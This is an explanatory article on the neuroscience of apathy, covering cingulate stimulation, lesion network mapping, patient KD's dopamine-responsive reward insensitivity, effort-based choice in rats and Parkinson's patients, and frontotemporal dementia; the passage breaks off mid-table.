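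The follow-up from Parvizi's laboratory also confirms that moving the stimulation by a few millimetres can change what a patient feels. Lyu and colleagues stimulated 660 sites in 63 people, covering the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain's inner surface. Neighbouring sites often produced quite different experiences, or none. The area around the anterior midcingulate was the most responsive, with patients feeling something at 71% of the sites on the left and 58% on the right.

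But the follow-up does not establish how common the determined feeling is. Of all the sites, 16% produced simple sensations or movements and 13% produced more complex experiences of the body. Lyu and colleagues grouped the sense of facing a challenge with other complex experiences, such as floating in space, and analysed them together. They also found that whether people felt anything depended heavily on a site's connections with the posterior insula, which they link to awareness of the body. Jahn's explanation could therefore still be correct.

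The evidence from the two men is also limited to what they said and how their bodies reacted, and doesn't include whether they kept at a difficult task for longer. Animal research tests effort more directly. Yong mentions an experiment in which rodents without an anterior cingulate gave up more easily when they had to climb a barrier to reach food.

### The brain's response to success

Pursuing a goal also requires noticing when an action has worked. About 300 milliseconds after people learn how they did, scalp electrodes record a different response to good news than to bad. Researchers call this difference the reward positivity, and have long argued about where in the brain it comes from. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source by testing people with frontal lobe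 damage.

Of the 72 stroke patients recruited, 68 completed the task. The patients saw a picture of a corridor that split in two and chose left or right. An apple or an orange then appeared, one fruit meaning the choice was correct and the other that it was wrong. The computer picked the fruit at random, so no one could do better with practice. Each patient made 200 choices.

In six patients the damage reached the caudal (rear) part of the right anterior cingulate, roughly the area Parvizi's team had stimulated. Their average response peaked at 0.05 microvolts, compared with 0.81 in the other 62 patients.

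Six is a small group, and the result depends partly on where the researchers looked. When they searched all the damaged areas without choosing any in advance, they found nothing statistically significant. They found the link when they tested five small regions suggested by their earlier work, and two of these, both on the right, were significant. In that earlier study, of people with epilepsy, the signal had seemed to come from the left. Oerlemans and colleagues think they had too few patients with left-sided damage to detect an effect there. They also tested some patients soon after a stroke and others much later, when the brain might have reorganised.

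The experiment measured whether the brain responded differently to success and failure, but it did not measure motivation. The patients did not have to work harder for a larger reward or start anything unprompted, and the six with almost no signal still completed the whole task when asked. Their damage may have interfered with learning which efforts bring rewards, and over months this could reduce a person's drive. To test that, researchers would need to measure the signal and apathy in the same patients. Later brain responses to the fruit were also weaker in these six, so the damage may have affected how they processed feedback more generally.

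### Lesions in different places

Cairns's patient had a cyst, the woman of 48 had strokes in the frontal lobes, and Grunsfeld and Login's patient had an injury to the caudate and thalamus. In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will* (2018), Darby, Joutsa and colleagues collected 28 cases of akinetic mutism or abulia to find out what such varied injuries had in common. Only 21% of the patients had damage in the anterior cingulate. Others had damage in the globus pallidus (29%), thalamus (25%), caudate (18%) or brainstem (11%).

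The researchers used lesion network mapping. They traced each injury onto a standard brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find regions whose activity tended to rise and fall with that of the injured spot. All 28 spots were connected in this way to the anterior cingulate. For comparison, the researchers also mapped 25 injuries that had paralysed one side of the body without removing the wish to move. Those spots had significantly weaker connections to the anterior cingulate.

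Darby and colleagues did the same for 50 people with alien limb syndrome, in which a hand or leg moves and the person feels that someone else is moving it. In 45 of them, the injured spot was connected to the precuneus. They concluded that the desire to act and the sense of being responsible for an action depend on separate networks.

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the method itself produces much of what it finds. The scans of healthy people amount to a large table in which each row lists one region's connections with all the others. For each injury, the method picks out the matching row, and it then combines the rows:

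map = connections of injury 1 + connections of injury 2 + … + connections of the last injury.

If the injuries are scattered widely enough, adding up their rows in the table of brain connections gives much the same result as adding up every row. The map then mostly shows which regions are well connected in anybody's brain. With 20 to 25 scattered injuries, a typical number for such studies, the map's correlation with the total of all rows was already above 0.62. This would explain why published maps for conditions as different as migraine, addiction and schizophrenia look so alike.

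Van den Heuvel and colleagues moved the alien limb injuries to random places 1,000 times, and the resulting maps typically correlated with the original at 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how they shuffled the injuries. They included the akinetic mutism map only in a visual comparison, where it resembled maps for several unrelated disorders. The anterior cingulate is also one of the regions that appear most often in these maps, so it is less impressive that all 28 akinetic mutism injuries were connected to it.

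Darby and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that comparing their injuries with ones that caused other symptoms would cancel out any bias towards well-connected regions. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reply that such comparisons largely repeat the first test, because a mixed set of other injuries also produces something close to the overall total. The 2018 study did find different centres for its two syndromes, but this could be because the injuries behind each syndrome clustered in different areas. When injuries cluster in one area, the map mainly reproduces that area's normal connections, so different centres would not necessarily reveal anything new about the symptoms.

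The argument continues. The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports that Michael Fox, who helped develop the method and co-wrote the 2018 study, has drafted a reply with his colleague Siddiqi. Other researchers say the critics exaggerated how much the maps overlap.

The list of injury sites does not depend on the disputed method. Most of the 28 patients had damage in the cingulate, caudate, globus pallidus or thalamus, which fits the idea that damage anywhere in Cummings's apathy loop can stop a person from acting. But the list, like his review, includes only people who already had the symptoms, so it cannot show how often such damage causes them.

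## Patient KD: lost response to reward, restored by drugs

Comparing the injuries of many patients shows roughly which structures matter for drive, but not what those structures do. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) instead reports a close study of one apathetic man, KD. He was 41 and had suffered small strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain, with more damage on the left. The researchers measured how he responded to money, gave him drugs that act on dopamine, and measured his response again.

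KD recovered physically within days, but his character had changed. He had been exuberant and outgoing, but now he was so reserved that, he said, his friends found him boring. He lost his job and did not apply for unemployment benefit. He had been keen on his music system, but after moving to a new flat he never set it up because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most days sitting at home until his flatmates came back and cooked. He knew he had changed but did not seem to mind.

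Masud Husain, one of the neurologists who studied KD, has since described a patient he calls David, who is apparently the same man, although some details differ. In Huberman Lab's *How to Improve Motivation & Overcome Procrastination*, Husain recalls that David showered only when his friends told him to. In this respect David resembled the patients with auto-activation deficit.

KD's doctors looked for simpler explanations. He scored below the cutoff for depression on three standard scales. Three neurologists examined him on four occasions and found normal strength, coordination and eye movements. A scan showed that the fibres supplying dopamine to his striatum were intact. But he scored 8 out of 12 for apathy on a scale of initiative and interest, where any score above 4 is abnormal.

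Adam and colleagues state that KD's verbal and practical IQ were both within the normal range, but they give no scores. A man who started well above average could decline considerably and still score in that range, so the case is much better evidence about drive than about intelligence.

### The traffic-light task

In the first experiment, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and had to move his eyes to a target at the side as soon as possible after it turned green. The amber light lasted three quarters of a second on average, but the time varied, so he could guess only roughly when green would come. Moving too early cost him 10p. Moving after green earned him a reward, in pence, of

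R = 150 × e^(−t/100),

where t is the time in milliseconds since the light turned green.

The reward shrinks fast. A movement 63 milliseconds after green earns about 80p (150 × e^(−0.63)), while one at 280 milliseconds earns about 9p (150 × e^(−2.8)). Healthy people's movements clustered around these two times. Reacting to a light with an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds, so people can earn 80p only if they prepare the movement during amber and risk the fine.

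The risk is worth taking. Someone who earned 80p on half of their early attempts and paid the fine on the other half would average 35p an attempt, almost four times the 9p earned by waiting. Even with one success in four, they would average 12.5p.

Adam and colleagues counted a movement as early if it came before green or less than 200 milliseconds after it. Among 13 healthy men of about KD's age, 42% of movements were early, and half of those came too soon and brought a fine. Only 8% of KD's movements were early. The healthy men also learned to take the risk, and their rate of early movements rose from 31% in the first hundred trials to 45% in the third hundred. KD's rate was 8% in his first hundred trials and 7% in his last.

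The difference was less extreme than these averages suggest, because the healthy men varied a lot. On the published figures, KD's rate of early movements was about 1.8 standard deviations below their average, although Adam and colleagues report 2.8. He earned 14p a trial, less than one standard deviation below their average of 18p.

KD then took a single dose of levodopa and repeated the task an hour later. Early movements rose from 14% of his movements in the first hundred trials to 43% in the last hundred. His ratio of successful early movements to ones that brought a fine was about 4 to 1, up from about 2 to 5 before the drug.

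The strokes cannot have healed in an hour, so KD had probably been able to time his eye movements to the light all along. The researchers also gave him the same instruction in both sessions, which was to make as much money as he could. He had showered when prompted, but when asked to make money he only waited for the green light. He began to go after the larger rewards only once he had taken the drug.

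The result could have other explanations, though. According to the review *Models of Impulsivity with a Focus on Waiting Impulsivity*, the traffic-light task also depends on the ability to judge time and on willingness to take risks. Levodopa might have improved KD's timing, or helped him learn from each win and fine, without making him more responsive to money.

### Moving faster towards the money

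In the second task, KD looked at a cross in the middle of the screen and then, as fast as he could, at a target that appeared to the left or right. He didn't have to guess the timing, and there were no fines. Only movements to one side were rewarded, with larger rewards for faster movements. The rewarded side switched without warning after every 10 to 14 trials.

Healthy people moved their eyes slightly faster towards the side that paid, at 206 milliseconds compared with 219 for the other side. KD took 235 milliseconds to one side and 236 to the other. Both times were within the normal range, but the money made no difference to his speed. An hour after his first dose of levodopa, he was 27 milliseconds faster towards the money, and the difference was already present in the first 40 trials.

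KD took levodopa for about six months, and his apathy improved moderately. His doctors then stopped it to try ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. He spent four weeks off both drugs before starting ropinirole. His results on the two tasks were as follows.

| | Early movements, traffic lights | Average reward per trial, traffic lights | Time to paying side | Time to other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
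| Healthy men | 42% | 18p | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 235 ms | 236 ms |
| KD an hour after one dose of levodopa | 14%, rising to 43% | higher than before | 211 ms | 238 ms |
| KD after 12 to 24 weeks on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 206 ms | 242 ms |
| KD after four weeks without drugs | close to the rate before treatment | 14p | no significant difference | no significant difference |
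| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 183 ms | 208 ms |

On ropinirole, KD earned as much per trial as the best of the healthy men. He talked more freely and took more interest in what was going on around him. His apathy score fell from 8 to 4, just inside the normal range. He found a job and had a new girlfriend. Husain remembers not recognising him in the waiting room because he had had a haircut and was wearing a suit.

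### Practice, expectation and recovery

KD was a single patient, and both he and his doctors knew what he was taking. If they expected him to improve, that could have affected how they rated his apathy and perhaps how hopefully he looked for work. Expectation seems much less likely to make someone's eyes move 27 milliseconds faster to one side than to the other.

Practice is not a good explanation either. Six healthy men repeated the tasks after an hour without taking anything, and their results barely changed. KD also lost his preference for the paying side during the four weeks without drugs, even though he'd had more practice by then. He was still faster to both sides than at the start, so practice probably increased his general speed somewhat.

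Adam and colleagues also gave 12 healthy people levodopa and a placebo, a week apart, with neither the participants nor the researchers knowing which was which. Levodopa did not make them move earlier or earn more. The drug therefore does not simply make everyone gamble more, although healthy people already responded to the rewards and had less room to improve. The researchers did not test ropinirole, the drug on which KD improved most, in healthy people.

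The evidence that the drugs changed KD's daily life is weaker than the evidence from the tasks. He started ropinirole more than 15 months after his strokes, and some patients, such as LD, the kitchen aide, regain their drive in time without effective treatment. His test results got worse when he stopped levodopa, but Adam and colleagues report no apathy score from those four weeks. A score showing that his apathy had also returned would make the case for the drugs much stronger.

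### Impulsive or less apathetic

Adam and colleagues considered whether KD had waited for green because he disliked taking risks. They argued that this would not easily explain the second task, where he had nothing to lose by moving quickly.

Later work with the traffic-light task raises a different problem: KD may have become more impulsive rather than less apathetic. In *Dissociable behavioural signatures of co-existing impulsivity and apathy in decision-making*, Petitet, Zhao, Husain and colleagues (2022) tested 60 healthy young adults. Participants squeezed a handgrip when the light turned green, for a top reward of either 20p or £1. They also filled in questionnaires about their impulsivity and apathy.

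More impulsive people responded earlier and earned more. Apathy made no significant difference to either. On average, participants squeezed harder when £1 was on offer, even though the extra force earned them nothing, but this increase was smaller in more apathetic people. Apathy's effect was small and only just statistically significant.

The study is a reason to be cautious about treating KD's early movements as a direct measure of his motivation, though differences among healthy students may not tell us much about a man who had two strokes. Another reason is that dopamine drugs like ropinirole can make some people with Parkinson's disease take more risks. The second task is better evidence that he had stopped responding to reward. Its result also matches the handgrip study, in which patients with auto-activation deficit did not squeeze harder for larger sums.

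### Reward insensitivity as an explanation of apathy

Adam and colleagues concluded that KD was apathetic at least partly because of reward insensitivity, meaning that the prospect of a reward no longer changed how he acted. Most of what people do without being told offers some reward, such as a wage, a meal or a friend's company. Someone no longer motivated by these rewards could still know how to get them but have no reason to try.

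The location of the strokes fits this idea. The researchers used scans of 12 healthy men to trace the connections that would normally pass through the damaged areas. The strokes had mainly damaged the part of the globus pallidus that connects with the underside and lower inner part of the frontal lobes, areas that help judge what things are worth. The part connected with the movement area was less affected.

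How the drugs helped is less clear. In Parkinson's disease, levodopa replaces dopamine the brain no longer produces, but KD's dopamine supply seemed normal. The extra dopamine may have acted on his undamaged striatum, the surviving parts of his globus pallidus or his frontal cortex, but the experiments could not show which.

KD's responses to the two drugs also make it doubtful that reward insensitivity was his whole problem. After 12 weeks on levodopa, he was 36 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side than the other side, compared with 25 milliseconds on ropinirole. The levodopa figure was nearly three times the difference in healthy people. Yet he improved much more in everyday life on ropinirole. If his apathy had depended only on how strongly he responded to reward, levodopa should have worked at least as well.

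Husain's later accounts make levodopa sound even less effective. In CortexCast's *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2025), he says it "didn't do very much", and on the Huberman podcast he says it made no difference to KD's behaviour or test results. The published measurements are more reliable than Husain's memory, and they show a clear effect on both tasks. But he may well be right that levodopa did little for KD's daily life. Perhaps getting out of a chair to look for work also requires some of the readiness to act that the traffic-light task detects, and that KD showed most on ropinirole.

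Results from Parkinson's disease also suggest that apathy has more than one cause. In *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy*, the pupils of more apathetic patients reacted less to rewards, but only when the patients were taking their dopamine medication and had to move their eyes to get the reward. According to Oxford University's *apathy and impulsivity*, a summary of research by Husain's group, these drugs increase the response to reward in patients with and without apathy, so chemical messengers other than dopamine may be involved.

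Husain says that when he asked KD what he would like to do at home, KD said he would like to listen to music. Connecting his music system would have taken about five minutes, but KD said that was too much effort. He could still name something he would enjoy, so part of the trouble may also have been that the work seemed too great. The eye-movement tasks could not test this, because moving one's eyes takes hardly any effort.

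## Dopamine and the willingness to make an effort

Psychologists have studied refusals like KD's in rats, because they can remove dopamine from one part of a rat's brain and then vary how hard the animal has to work for food. John Salamone designed a test using a T-shaped maze, with four food pellets in one arm and two in the other. In some sessions, the rat had to climb a barrier to reach the four pellets.

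Healthy rats usually climbed a barrier to reach four food pellets rather than take two from the unblocked arm of the maze. Rats that had lost dopamine from the nucleus accumbens, at the lower end of the striatum, more often settled for the two. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) reviews control experiments that help explain why. Without the barrier, the depleted rats still went for the four pellets, so they remembered where the food was and preferred more of it. They also climbed the barrier when the other arm was empty, which showed that they were strong enough to climb but gave up the larger meal when they could get a smaller one for less work.

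*A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* reports that the rats were also slower to set off, whatever the maze contained, and that when only one arm had food, their preference for it weakened slightly. Both effects were temporary.

In another test, a rat can press a lever five times for a pellet it likes, or eat ordinary chow without pressing. Healthy rats get most of their food by pressing. Dopamine-blocking drugs make them press less and eat much more chow. Rats that have eaten beforehand also press less, but they eat less chow as well, which suggests that the drugs do not simply take away hunger.

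A complete lack of dopamine is fatal. In the 1990s Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice that could not make dopamine. A few weeks after birth the mice hardly moved, stopped eating and starved with food beside them. Injections of levodopa restored their feeding. Because these mice had such severe trouble moving, they are weaker evidence about motivation than Salamone's rats, which could climb when they had to.

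### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the motivation to pursue it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Rats can't report pleasure, so researchers look for the licking movements that rats characteristically make when they taste something sweet.

Salamone and colleagues describe an experiment that tested both rats' willingness to work for sugar and their liking for it. The rats could press a lever for a strong sugar solution or drink a weaker one without pressing. Tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine, made them press less and drink more of the weak solution. But they still preferred the strong solution when both were freely available, and they responded to the taste of sugar as before. The drug reduced their willingness to work for the sugar without reducing their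 liking for it.

Raising dopamine has roughly the opposite effect. *Putting desire on a budget* describes mice with increased dopamine that could press a lever for sweet food or eat free chow in their home cages. They pressed for longer at a time and tolerated having to press more for the food, but the proportion of sweet food in their diet did not change. The increased dopamine affected how much they worked more than what they chose to eat.

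KD's remark that he would like to listen to music resembles this pattern, though saying he would enjoy music is not the same as enjoying it.

### A formula for effort

Researchers often describe these choices with a simple formula:

value = reward − k × effort²

Here *k* expresses how heavily effort counts against the reward for a particular person. Because the formula squares effort, doubling the effort makes the cost four times as great. People are not perfectly consistent, so a second formula, called a logistic rule, turns the value into a probability:

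probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × value))

In this version, doing nothing is worth zero, so a person has a 50% chance of accepting an offer worth zero. The parameter β measures how closely a person's choices follow the values.

Suppose an evening of music is worth 10 to someone, setting up the music system takes 2 units of effort, and β is 1. If *k* is 2, the value is 10 − (2 × 4) = 2, and the person has an 88% chance of doing it. If *k* rises to 3, the value falls to 10 − (3 × 4) = −2, and the chance drops to 12%, even though the person likes music as much as before and still knows how to connect the cables.

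A weaker response to reward can produce the same refusal. If *k* stays at 2 but the music counts for only 6, the value is again −2. So researchers can't tell from one refusal whether the effort seems greater or the reward seems smaller. To find out, they have to offer many combinations of effort and reward.

*Heightened effort discounting is a common feature of both apathy and fatigue* (Jurgelis, Chong and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of the formula in 103 healthy adults, and the version with squared effort fitted best. People with a higher *k* rated themselves as both more apathetic and more tired, so a high *k* is not a specific sign of apathy.

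### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

People with Parkinson's disease have too little dopamine, and medication partly makes up for the shortage, so researchers can compare the same person on medication and after a night without it. About 40% of patients are apathetic, according to *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*.

In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015) tested 26 Parkinson's patients without apathy and 26 healthy people. On a screen, each person saw a tree with 1 to 15 apples and a bar showing how hard they would have to squeeze a handgrip to get them. The six effort levels ran from 60% to 110% of the person's strongest squeeze. The researchers then worked out the effort level each person would accept half the time.

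On medication, that level averaged 4.34 on the six-level scale, compared with 3.89 off medication. The patients' strongest squeeze hardly changed, so the drugs had made them more willing to make an effort rather than stronger. For a single apple, patients accepted less effort than healthy people did, on or off medication. For the largest rewards, patients on medication accepted more effort than healthy people did. The apples were worth no money, so it is less certain that the patients would choose the same way in daily life.

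Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018) studied apathy itself in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*. They recruited 39 patients, 21 of them apathetic, and 32 healthy people. They used a similar task with easier squeezes, and told participants that each apple was worth a penny. Each participant considered 180 offers covering all combinations of six rewards and six levels of effort.

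On medication, apathetic patients accepted 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients and 15 points fewer than healthy people. Medication raised acceptance by an average of 6 points. Apathetic patients turned down more of the small rewards, particularly those that required little effort, but they worked as hard as anyone else when the reward was large enough. Medication, by contrast, mainly made patients more willing to squeeze hard for large rewards, whether or not they were apathetic.

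Weakness does not explain the apathetic patients' refusals. They did not rate the squeezes as more demanding, and once they had accepted an offer they squeezed as hard as the others.

Le Heron and colleagues concluded that rewards motivate apathetic patients less. Under the formula, another possibility is that doing anything at all carries a fixed penalty for them. If that penalty equalled the value of two apples, an offer of one apple would never be worthwhile, however easy it was to earn, while an offer of fifteen would lose little of its appeal. If each apple counted for less, the largest offers would lose the most value, and patients would begin to refuse large rewards that took a lot of effort. The choices patients made without medication look more like this second pattern.

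Dopamine may also affect willingness to make a mental effort, though the evidence from animals and people differs. Salamone and colleagues cite a study in which dopamine-blocking drugs made rats avoid physical effort but not mental effort. Le Heron, Morris and Manohar (2025) report in *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens* that medication made Parkinson's patients more willing to make both kinds of effort.

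### What the pupils show

Pupils widen when people expect a reward, so researchers can measure sensitivity to reward without asking anyone to make a choice. Muhammed, Manohar and colleagues (2016), in *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy*, tested 40 patients, 30 of them both on and off medication. Before each trial, a recorded voice announced whether the person could win nothing, up to 10p or up to 50p by looking quickly at a target.

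The difference in pupil widening between 50p and 0p was smaller in more apathetic patients. The correlation was −0.56 on medication and −0.41 off it (−1 would be a perfect relationship). Medication strengthened the pupil response about equally in apathetic and other patients. It brought the apathetic patients up to the level of healthy people of their age, but the other patients still responded more strongly than the apathetic ones. The researchers also recorded the patients' heartbeats during sleep and found no sign that a general fault in the nerves controlling the pupils and heart explained the difference.

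Medication made the speed of the patients' eye movements depend more on the reward, but apathy had no significant effect on this dependence. A patient's pupils could therefore respond weakly to money even when their eyes moved faster for it.

*Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* (2021) only partly confirmed these results. It included 22 patients, eight of them apathetic. In half the trials they had to move their eyes to get the money, and in the rest they only had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. When patients were on medication and had to move, apathy correlated with the pupil response at −0.47. The correlation was −0.12 when they did not have to move, and −0.09 when they moved without medication. Medication made no overall difference to the pupils, contrary to the 2016 result.

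Apathy may weaken the link between reward and action, which would fit the handgrip experiment on auto-activation deficit, but these results do not establish it. A correlation that is statistically significant in one condition and not in another does not show that the two conditions differ. With only eight apathetic patients, chance could explain much of the pattern.

### One fault or several

Researchers disagree about whether apathy and dopamine affect the same part of a choice. In Le Heron and colleagues' 2018 study, they affected responses to different offers, while in the 2016 pupil study, both affected the response to reward. Neither study found that medication helped apathetic patients more than others. One might expect it to do so if a lack of dopamine were their particular problem.

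In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025) used the apple task with 62 patients, half of whom had depression. They estimated separately how much each person's choices depended on reward and on effort. In patients without depression, medication increased the influence of reward but did not significantly change the influence of effort. If that is right, the patients in the earlier studies may have taken on hard squeezes because the apples appealed to them more, rather than because the effort bothered them less.

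Reward had much less influence on the depressed patients, and medication did not change this. These patients were also more apathetic, so the study can't cleanly separate the effects of apathy from those of depression. Costello and colleagues also found that a formula using effort itself fitted the choices better than one using effort squared, so the standard formula is not settled.

*Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes patients early in the disease who were not taking medication. They squeezed a handgrip less hard than healthy people did, particularly for small rewards, and the difference was greatest in those who had lost the most dopamine endings in the putamen. This complicates the picture further because it links dopamine to small rewards, which Le Heron and colleagues had linked to apathy rather than medication.

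In their 2025 review, Le Heron and colleagues suggest that a lack of dopamine may help bring on apathy but matter less once the apathy is established. They point out that doctors set the dose to control movement, which may not be the right dose for motivation. Testing patients on a higher dose as well could help settle the question.

Apathy may also arise in different ways in different people. *Dysfunctional effort-based decision-making underlies apathy in genetic cerebral small vessel disease* reports that apathetic patients with an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels turned down low rewards, much like apathetic patients with Parkinson's. But in *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort*, the more apathetic participants gave too much weight to effort when choosing between everyday activities. Their apathy was mostly mild, and their task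 was very different from squeezing a handgrip for small sums of money.

### How well thinking survives

Parkinson's patients can lose motivation without an obvious loss of intelligence, but few of these experiments measured intelligence properly. In the 2018 study, apathetic patients averaged 89 out of 100 on a short test of memory, language and other abilities, and the other patients averaged 94, a difference that was not statistically significant. The apathetic patients did no worse at repeating strings of digits. In the 2016 pupil study, the two groups scored almost the same on another short test. Doctors screen for dementia with short tests like these, and someone can do well on them after losing a good deal of reasoning ability.

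Costello and colleagues came closer to measuring IQ by using a reading test that estimates it from how well people pronounce irregular words. Patients with depression averaged 114 and those without averaged 113, but reward influenced the two groups' choices very differently. Reading relies on knowledge people already have, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the patients could still solve new problems.

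Larger reviews give more reason for doubt. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found a link between apathy and performance on cognitive tests. It also discusses other studies that found no link.

The stage of the disease may explain some of the disagreement. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* distinguishes an early form, which often accompanies anxiety and depression, from a late form that comes with failing executive functions and can precede dementia. Apathy affects about 30% of newly diagnosed patients and about 50% of patients late in the disease. Patients with the early form are better evidence that drive can fail while intelligence survives.

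### Apathy after brain-stimulation surgery

Some patients become apathetic when doctors reduce their medication. This can happen after deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small part of the basal ganglia, to improve movement. Patients who move better need less medication, but their motivation may also have depended on it.

Del-Monte and colleagues summarise two studies of such patients by Thobois and colleagues. In the first, 34 patients were apathetic after surgery and 29 were not. A dopamine agonist, the same type of drug as KD's ropinirole, could reverse the apathy. In the second, 19 patients took the agonist piribedil and 18 took a placebo, and apathy fell significantly more with piribedil.

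This is stronger evidence for a role for dopamine than comparing apathetic patients with others, because it shows what happens when dopamine treatment goes down and then up again. But the surgery may also contribute. Some researchers think the stimulation causes apathy, while others think it energises patients. The 2025 review reports that apathy can appear or lift after surgery, probably depending on exactly where the electrodes are.

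### Gambling and buying on dopamine drugs

Dopamine agonists can also make people pursue some rewards far too much. Some patients gamble, shop or eat compulsively, or become preoccupied with sex. Doctors call these impulse control disorders. Other patients spend hours sorting objects or taking them apart without any purpose. A survey of 3,090 patients by Weintraub and colleagues in 2010 found impulse control disorders in about 17% of those taking an agonist and 7% of those who were not.

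These disorders can begin at any stage of Parkinson's, because they depend more on the drugs than on how far the disease has advanced. This makes intellectual decline an unlikely general explanation. A patient can understand the odds at a casino and still be unable to stay away. But doctors would need test results from before and after the gambling began to show that a patient's intelligence had not changed.

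Even patients without such problems can respond more strongly to rewards on medication than healthy people do. This happened in Chong and colleagues' study and among the patients without apathy in the 2016 pupil study. Neither study included anyone with a history of these disorders.

Many patients are both apathetic and impulsive, which is hard to explain if apathy comes from too little dopamine and impulsiveness from too much. Le Heron and colleagues suggest in their 2025 review that the same fault can appear as either, depending on the situation. A person who gives up easily may seem impulsive when there is something else to do and apathetic when there isn't. The reviewers think compulsive gambling and buying, like addiction, probably have more to do with changes in the brain systems for habits.

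### How often treatment works

The evidence that drugs relieve apathy is limited, and the results vary widely between patients. Piribedil reduced apathy that had developed after surgery, but another agonist, rotigotine, had no significant benefit for apathy in a trial in Parkinson's disease. In the apple task, medication helped on average, but some patients accepted more offers without it. Depressed patients in Costello and colleagues' study accepted fewer offers on medication than off it.

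Drugs that act on other chemical messengers may help some of the remaining patients. The 2025 review reports significant benefits from cholinesterase inhibitors, dementia drugs that raise acetylcholine levels. Methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises both dopamine and noradrenaline, reduced apathy in a small group. The antidepressant vortioxetine also reduced apathy, but the patients all knew they were taking it, so their expectations could have affected the result. The US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any drug for apathy in Parkinson's disease when the review appeared.

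The stage of the disease may help doctors predict whose apathy will respond to dopamine drugs. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes early apathy and apathy after surgery as at least partly responsive, but late apathy as no longer responsive. By then the damage extends well beyond the dopamine system. The 2021 pupil study likewise distinguishes apathy that dopamine can reverse from a resistant kind, which may result from shrinkage of the nucleus accumbens and caudate. More dopamine may help little if the cells that should respond to it have died.

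## Apathy in frontotemporal dementia and other degenerative diseases

Late in Parkinson's disease, apathy usually accompanies failing executive functions. In frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases that shrink the frontal and temporal lobes, apathy can be one of the first things a family notices. The behavioural variant changes people's character and conduct before it obviously affects their memory.

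In *Case Report* (2022), de França, Barreto and colleagues describe a housewife who became afraid of burglars at 89. A psychiatrist diagnosed major depression and prescribed the antidepressant sertraline, and she improved within weeks. A few months later she had become inactive and withdrawn. Like the professor with the caudate strokes, she rarely spoke unless someone spoke to her, though she did ask for food and drink. She still reacted emotionally only to her little great-grandson. The psychiatrist doubled the dose, then suspected that the drug was causing the apathy and gradually stopped it, but neither step helped.

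Three years later her character changed again. She insulted the people who looked after her and tried to touch taxi drivers sexually. Eventually she stopped speaking and walking, and she died at 96. A scan had shown shrinkage in her frontal, temporal and parietal lobes.

Early in the disease, the patient described by de França and colleagues could still find her way around and recognise friends and relatives. They give no IQ or memory scores, so her case shows only that her family noticed the apathy before any memory failure. She was also much older than most people with this disease.

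Her early withdrawal is typical, though. According to *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, families often complain that a patient left alone "just sits around the house". *Prevalence, treatment, and neural correlates of apathy in different forms of dementia* lists the six core features that doctors look for: apathy, disinhibition, loss of empathy, changed eating habits, repetitive behaviour and executive problems. Two people can qualify for the diagnosis without sharing any of these features, so the diagnosis alone reveals little about a patient's drive or reasoning.

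### Diagnosing and scoring apathy

The psychiatrist Robert Marin first defined apathy as a syndrome more than 30 years ago. *Distinguishing apathy from depression* explains that he excluded people whose loss of motivation came from cognitive impairment, emotional distress or reduced consciousness. In 2021, a group of experts published criteria that take nearly the opposite approach to cognition and apply only to people who have dementia or a milder cognitive disorder.

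Steffens, Fahed and colleagues (2022), in *The neurobiology of apathy in depression and neurocognitive impairment in older adults*, reprint the 2021 criteria in full. The person must have at least one symptom in at least two of these areas:

- initiative, such as starting fewer chores, hobbies or conversations
- interest, such as being less curious about events or about friends and family
- emotional expression, such as showing less affection or reacting less to good and bad news.

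The symptoms must last or keep returning for at least four weeks, differ from the person's usual behaviour and cause real difficulty in daily life. The criteria are not met if psychiatric illness, physical disability, reduced consciousness or a drug fully explains the symptoms. *Apathy Assessment in Neurocognitive Disorders*, published in September 2026, still treats these criteria as current.

The housewife had symptoms in at least two areas, since she did less and showed less emotion. KD, the man whose response to reward returned on dopamine drugs, also had clear symptoms, but he would probably not qualify under the 2021 criteria, because they require a cognitive disorder and his IQ was in the normal range. A study that selects patients by these criteria therefore can't show how often apathy occurs in people whose thinking is intact. An earlier set of criteria, from 2018, does not require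 a cognitive disorder.

Researchers measure the severity of apathy with questionnaires such as the Dimensional Apathy Scale, which has 24 statements, each scored from 0 to 3. *Functional connectivity correlates of reduced goal-directed behaviors in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia* gives example statements from the scale's three parts. Higher scores mean more apathy, so someone who never sets goals gets 3 points for "I set goals for myself". The maximum total is 72, and *Unawareness of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* used a cutoff of 29.

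| Part of the scale (8 statements each) | Example | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
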